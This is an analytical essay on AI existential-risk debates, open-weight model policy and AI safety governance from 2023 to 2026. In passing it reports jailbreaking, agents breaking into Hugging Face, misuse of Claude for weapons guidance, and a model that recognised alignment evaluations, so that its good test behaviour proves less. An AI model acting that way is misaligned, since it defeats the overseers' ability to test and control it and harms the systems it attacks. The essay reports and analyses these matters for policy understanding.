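If the loss L is infinite, the expected loss is also infinite for any probability p above zero. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would then outweigh every problem with a finite loss, and it could not be ranked below a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

But the argument for concern doesn't depend on infinity. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. Both numbers are finite, so a government could compare them with the death toll of a pandemic, roughly as the one-sentence statement does. *Big bang, low bar* defends the discussion on a general principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

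The result now depends entirely on p, which is hard to estimate. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. Chollet would presumably put it near zero, and there is no record of past cases to settle the disagreement. Pineau's problem also returns if L includes everyone who might live in future, as many writers on existential risk think it should, because L is then so large that almost any p gives a huge expected loss. A better question for policy is how far a particular measure would reduce p, and at what cost, but slide 142 doesn't address it.

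### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The pause letter's first footnote cites "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Its four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, criticised the letter in a statement through the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but found these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they attribute the harm to the acts of people and companies that deploy automated systems, and ask regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Bender and the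 sociologist Alex Hanna later gave examples of such harm in Scientific American, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination.

The Future of Life Institute answered that it was concerned about present harms too, and that the two kinds of work were "not mutually exclusive". That is true in principle, but the critics were describing what happens in practice. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes, premise by premise, a version of the objection in which talk of extinction inflates hype and investment, and the hype draws attention from real harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which sped up development, and that this speed made people worry about extinction.

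Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested how news about AI affects ordinary readers' views of its risks in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

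The existential headlines did make people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. A distraction effect would show up as lower ratings for immediate harms:

| Experiment | Participants | Change in ratings of immediate harms after existential headlines |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability +0.18 (scale of 1 to 5) |
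| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood +0.36, impact −0.42 (1 to 10) |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability +0.12 (1 to 5); likelihood +0.07, impact +0.11 (1 to 10) |

After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested, only the February result was statistically significant, and it was the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. The drop of 0.42 in May fits the argument but narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051), and it didn't recur in June with a larger American sample. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

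This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses, at least immediately afterwards. It is limited evidence about institutions, because a survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk highly, while parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

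Benaich reports on slide 144 that publications on AI ethics still "significantly outnumber" those on existential or extreme risk, so the newer subject hadn't crowded out the older one in academic research. But publication counts don't measure which concerns get ministers' attention. He also writes on the same slide that safety has "taken centre-stage", which was the complaint in the DAIR statement.

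### Is it safer to release a model or to keep it?

Slide 146 covers a more practical dispute, over open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban accounts and fix faults as they appear. OpenAI, for example, screened customers' training data before letting them fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on it. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these controls. Nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them, and anyone with some skill can train away the safeguards. In return, outsiders can inspect the model, and researchers and small companies can use it on equal terms. Meta made people who downloaded Llama 2 promise not to use it maliciously, but Benaich doubted that anyone would enforce the promise.

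He found little actual damage in 2023. The best-known criminal model, WormGPT, used an old open model and worked badly. Proprietary models weren't reliably safe either, because users could often bypass their safeguards through prompting, a practice called jailbreaking.

The 2026 edition has stronger examples for both sides. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude, Anthropic's proprietary model, to develop guidance software for weapons, and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Private weights didn't prevent serious misuse, but Anthropic was able to detect and report it, which is much harder for a developer whose model runs on other people's machines. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, commercial models refused to help investigate because the requests contained attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

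Each camp's view of the danger also suited its commercial interests. The lab leaders who signed the extinction statement sold access to proprietary models, so restrictions on open release would have hurt them less than Meta, where LeCun and Pineau worked. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments, but they don't show which side is right.

### How the argument has moved since

The debate cooled before it picked up again. In the 2024 edition, Benaich and Chalmers reported that talk of existential risk had subsided, especially after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Companies that had warned of extinction were now busy selling products. As late as March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) observed that people had "moved on" to using AI for work, school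 and birthday parties.

The main figures in the dispute hardly changed their views. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit with $30 million to build "non-agentic" AI, which doesn't act on its own, to help keep other systems safe. He told Fortune (2025) that even a 1% chance of extinction was unacceptable. He and Hinton both signed a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it was safe. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter.

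LeCun, who has left Meta to found a company working on alternatives to LLMs, still considers talk of existential risk ridiculous, according to an October 2025 New York Times opinion piece, *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*. Fortune (2026) reported in May that his advice on warnings of mass unemployment was "Don't listen to CEOs", because they have an interest in making their products seem powerful. Bender and Hanna expanded their case against AI hype into a 2025 book, *The AI Con*. Andreessen's firm still promotes his view and has reissued a June 2023 conversation about his essay as *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*.

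The labs' positions shifted more than those of the people debating existential risk. By the 2026 edition, Benaich described leaders of frontier labs who wanted ways to slow their own industry down but disagreed about outside evaluation and how much discretion each lab should keep.

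## What did the report say about governments and the UK AI Safety Summit, and what followed?

In 2023, governments took up the question of how far outsiders should check AI labs' work, which lab leaders returned to in 2026. Benaich covers the governments' first answers in the Politics section of the 2023 deck. In his executive summary, he describes a world divided into "clear regulatory camps", with slower progress on global rules. The deck came out almost three weeks before the UK AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November 2023. He gives the summit one bullet point, on slide 126, where he expects Britain to bring together "major democracies and China".

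### A map with three camps

Slide 122 lists three ways to regulate AI: rely on existing law, write new law for AI, or ban particular services such as ChatGPT. The next three slides replace the third option with a mixed approach. Here, "foundation models" means general-purpose models such as LLMs.

| Approach | Examples | Position in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | UK, India | Current regulators and privacy law handle AI; the UK adds principles for regulators to follow |
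| New AI law | EU, China | The EU's draft AI Act sets duties by how risky a system's use is, with extra ones for foundation models; China requires labels on AI-generated content, registration of algorithms and censorship |
| Mixed | US, Canada | The US relies on voluntary promises nationally while some states pass binding laws; Canada is drafting a law for high-risk uses only |

Benaich most sharply criticizes the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Some of them involved evaluation by third parties, but he points out that nobody had specified who the evaluators would be, and that a company could in theory ignore their findings.

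This overview was soon out of date. Eighteen days after the report came out, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that binding rule in January 2025, and Canada's bill died the same month when the parliamentary session ended. Benaich described the EU's duties for foundation models as if they were settled, but negotiators were still arguing over the draft. The final AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets basic duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for those that pose a "systemic risk".

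### Britain's £100 million

In March 2023, British ministers promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation". The UK Government's *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation* set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness. Existing bodies such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Competition and Markets Authority would apply them in their own sectors, and any legal duty to consider them would wait until "parliamentary time allows". This approach works reasonably well when a hospital or a bank uses AI, but less well for a general-purpose model, which can be used in every sector at once. None of these regulators had the job of testing such a model.

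Benaich writes on slide 123 that Britain invested an initial £100 million in a taskforce "focused on frontier model safety". The sum is right, but safety was only part of the original purpose. Ministers announced the money on 24 April in the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. They also wanted "sovereign" British capability, wider use of AI across the economy and better public services, and they planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public procurement.

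Seven weeks later, in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak cited the same £100 million as proof that Britain was dedicating more money to AI safety than any other government. The one-sentence statement on extinction came out during those weeks, and Sunak mentioned AI pioneers' warnings about "the most extreme risks of all".

He appointed Hogarth as chair that June. Hogarth had declared a stake in Anthropic the year before, and he agreed to steps that included selling his personal holdings in such companies, according to the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. On 7 September the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), the responsible department had only one frontier AI researcher among about 1,500 civil servants when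 Hogarth arrived. Eleven weeks later his researchers had more than 50 years of frontier AI experience between them. Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework".

Testing models requires access to them, and Benaich describes a special agreement giving Britain early access to the most advanced models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. This is more definite than his source, because Sunak had announced "early or priority access". Priority access could mean much less, since it might begin only after a model was on sale and so give no warning before its release. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies had pledged to share. The announcements mention no legal duty to provide anything.

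### Were the labs filling a vacuum?

Benaich found little finished work at the international level. The EU and US were preparing a non-binding code of conduct, the G7 had planned a "Hiroshima process" on generative AI, and the UN had opened a consultation. He says on slide 127 that the largest labs were "trying to fill the vacuum".

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the Frontier Model Forum to promote responsible development and share knowledge with policymakers. Altman had toured the world's capitals, proposing licences for powerful models and mandatory independent audits. Mustafa Suleyman, head of the AI company Inflection, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer had outlined a three-tier global structure.

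OpenAI also argued that the world would eventually need an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to audit labs and enforce safety standards. Benaich writes on slide 126 that such ideas "remain confined to academic papers", but his next slide contradicts this. IAEA inspectors can enter nuclear sites because states have signed agreements that let them in, so an AI agency would also need governments to agree, which they were struggling to do. It would have a harder job than the IAEA, whose inspectors can weigh uranium, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them.

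Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was something a company could do alone. It works roughly like this:

1. Anthropic defines a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.
2. It tests its models for abilities that would place them at a higher level.
3. Each level requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter internal access, outside evaluation and red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave.
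4. If a model's abilities get ahead of the safeguards, Anthropic pauses until the safeguards catch up.

In 2022, Benaich and Hogarth predicted that an elected politician in the UK, US or EU would back regulating AI labs like biosafety labs. None did, so a company was the first to adopt the idea, as a rule for itself.

The labs may have wanted to write their own rules before someone else did. Licences cost a start-up or an open-model developer proportionally more than they cost OpenAI. In May 2023, during a tour in which he called for regulation, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, but it suggested he preferred some regulators' rules to others'.

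The more generous reading is that somebody had to act and governments couldn't yet. Hogarth's lone researcher is good evidence for this. The labs' voluntary offer of access also let the taskforce start work without waiting years for a law, and compulsory audits would have bound the companies that proposed them. In October 2023 it was hard to choose between these readings, because few of the promises had cost a company much. The pause promised in Anthropic's policy was the most likely to become expensive.

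### What the summit produced

In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and systems that people might fail to control. The declaration doesn't use the word "extinction". The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which they accepted might differ. In effect, this did not change the division between Benaich's regulatory camps. The declaration contains no penalties or binding duties.

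Still, both the United States and China signed it despite their dispute over advanced chips. That mattered because almost any global regime would need some kind of agreement between them.

The summit's other main agreement, on testing, did not include China. Ten countries, the EU and nine companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind as one) discussed the subject on the second day. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed that models should be tested for dangerous capabilities before and after release, and governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders carried out the tests. The UK Government presented this as a move away from leaving safety solely to the companies, which is a fair description of the change in testing. But the companies kept the final decision, because no government gained the power to demand a model or block its release.

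The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, wrote that 30 countries, the EU and the UN joined the report's first advisory meeting. Britain turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, which Hogarth continued to chair.

### From safety to security

By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before release. It looked at whether models could help people carry out chemical, biological or cyber attacks, whether they could copy themselves or deceive people, how well their safeguards held, and how they affected society.

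It is less clear how much access the institute had. Hogarth didn't name the companies whose models it was testing, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three companies had not yet given the institute the pre-release access they had agreed to. Both accounts can be true, because nine companies had taken part in the Bletchley talks and the institute could have been testing models from the others.

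The institute now gets the access that Sunak announced, at least from Anthropic. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it describes testing a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, so good behaviour in the tests is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

In February 2025, under a Labour government, the body became the AI Security Institute. The UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and specified that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that its work wouldn't change. Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start, which is only partly right, because his plan a year earlier had also included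 the effects of AI on individuals and society, with a research director to lead that work. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, warned that a range of harms might go unaddressed.

On the day of the renaming, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore AI in public services. A government that hopes to use a company's products has some reason to test them leniently. There is no evidence that this affected a result, but it complicates the taskforce's original claim to be a neutral third party.

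The UK government has also returned to the growth aims of April 2023. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that AI policy and work with the institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July, while a separate new AI Taskforce would look for growth opportunities.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The Seoul summit in May 2024 added more detail to the Bletchley agreements than any other later summit. Sixteen companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, signed voluntary commitments, according to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. More companies had joined by February 2025.

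The law firm Freshfields explains that under the commitments, each company publishes the point at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and promises not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risk below that point. The commitments extend an approach close to Anthropic's 2023 policy to much of the industry. They also have the same weakness, which is that each company chooses its own threshold and no outside body decides whether a model has crossed it.

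Governments could have supplied a common standard. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* reports that 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop risk thresholds together in the following months. The declaration from the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, covered open, inclusive and ethical AI but contained no thresholds. Britain, which had started the series, declined to sign because the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. The United States didn't sign either. India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, by then renamed from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Impact Summit, with more emphasis on development and access to AI.

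### Was the forecast right?

On slide 157, Benaich predicted "limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments" over the next twelve months. The forecast was hard to get wrong because he didn't define "limited". The State of AI Report scorecard counts it as correct because the summit commitments stayed voluntary. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* instead cites the lack of a "binding global enforcement regime". That test is easier to pass, because the forecast would still count as correct if governments had signed a binding treaty that wasn't global or had no enforcer.

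Such a treaty did appear within the twelve months. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024, and the UK, the US and the EU signed that day. States that ratify it must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The authors don't mention it in either of their explanations, although it is the best evidence against their grade.

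The convention is progress, but "limited" progress, so it isn't enough to overturn the grade. It needed five ratifications to take effect and could not have had them in time to enter into force before October 2024. It exempts national security and lets each state choose whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means. It also doesn't require anyone to test a frontier model.

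The EU AI Act is a stronger law, which includes fines and places duties on foreign companies that sell in Europe. It doesn't count against the forecast either, because Benaich was predicting global governance and the Act is the law of one bloc. Still, regional regulators are a greater concern for AI developers in 2026 than anything their governments signed at a summit.

### Back to voluntary promises

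The main American initiative of 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, resembles the July 2023 commitments that Benaich criticised. It is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September, according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. This partly answers Benaich's question about who the third parties would be. However, the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until the end of January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

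Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that cited this decision and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The decision supports the less generous reading of 2023, since it shows that a company can rewrite its own rule when the rule becomes inconvenient. But a lab that stops alone may fall behind its rivals, and no government had made a rule to stop them all, for which a company's promise was a poor substitute.

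Lab leaders have since looked for ways to slow down together. On 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web covered the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). OpenAI suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate, but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the measure would be easy to game and would miss much of what makes models capable.

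Even a good measure might not be enough, because competitors that agree to restrain themselves risk breaking competition law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Chatbot subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

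Britain is again seeking an international agreement on AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it would take national laws or a treaty to make any agreed principles binding. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham wants the principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.
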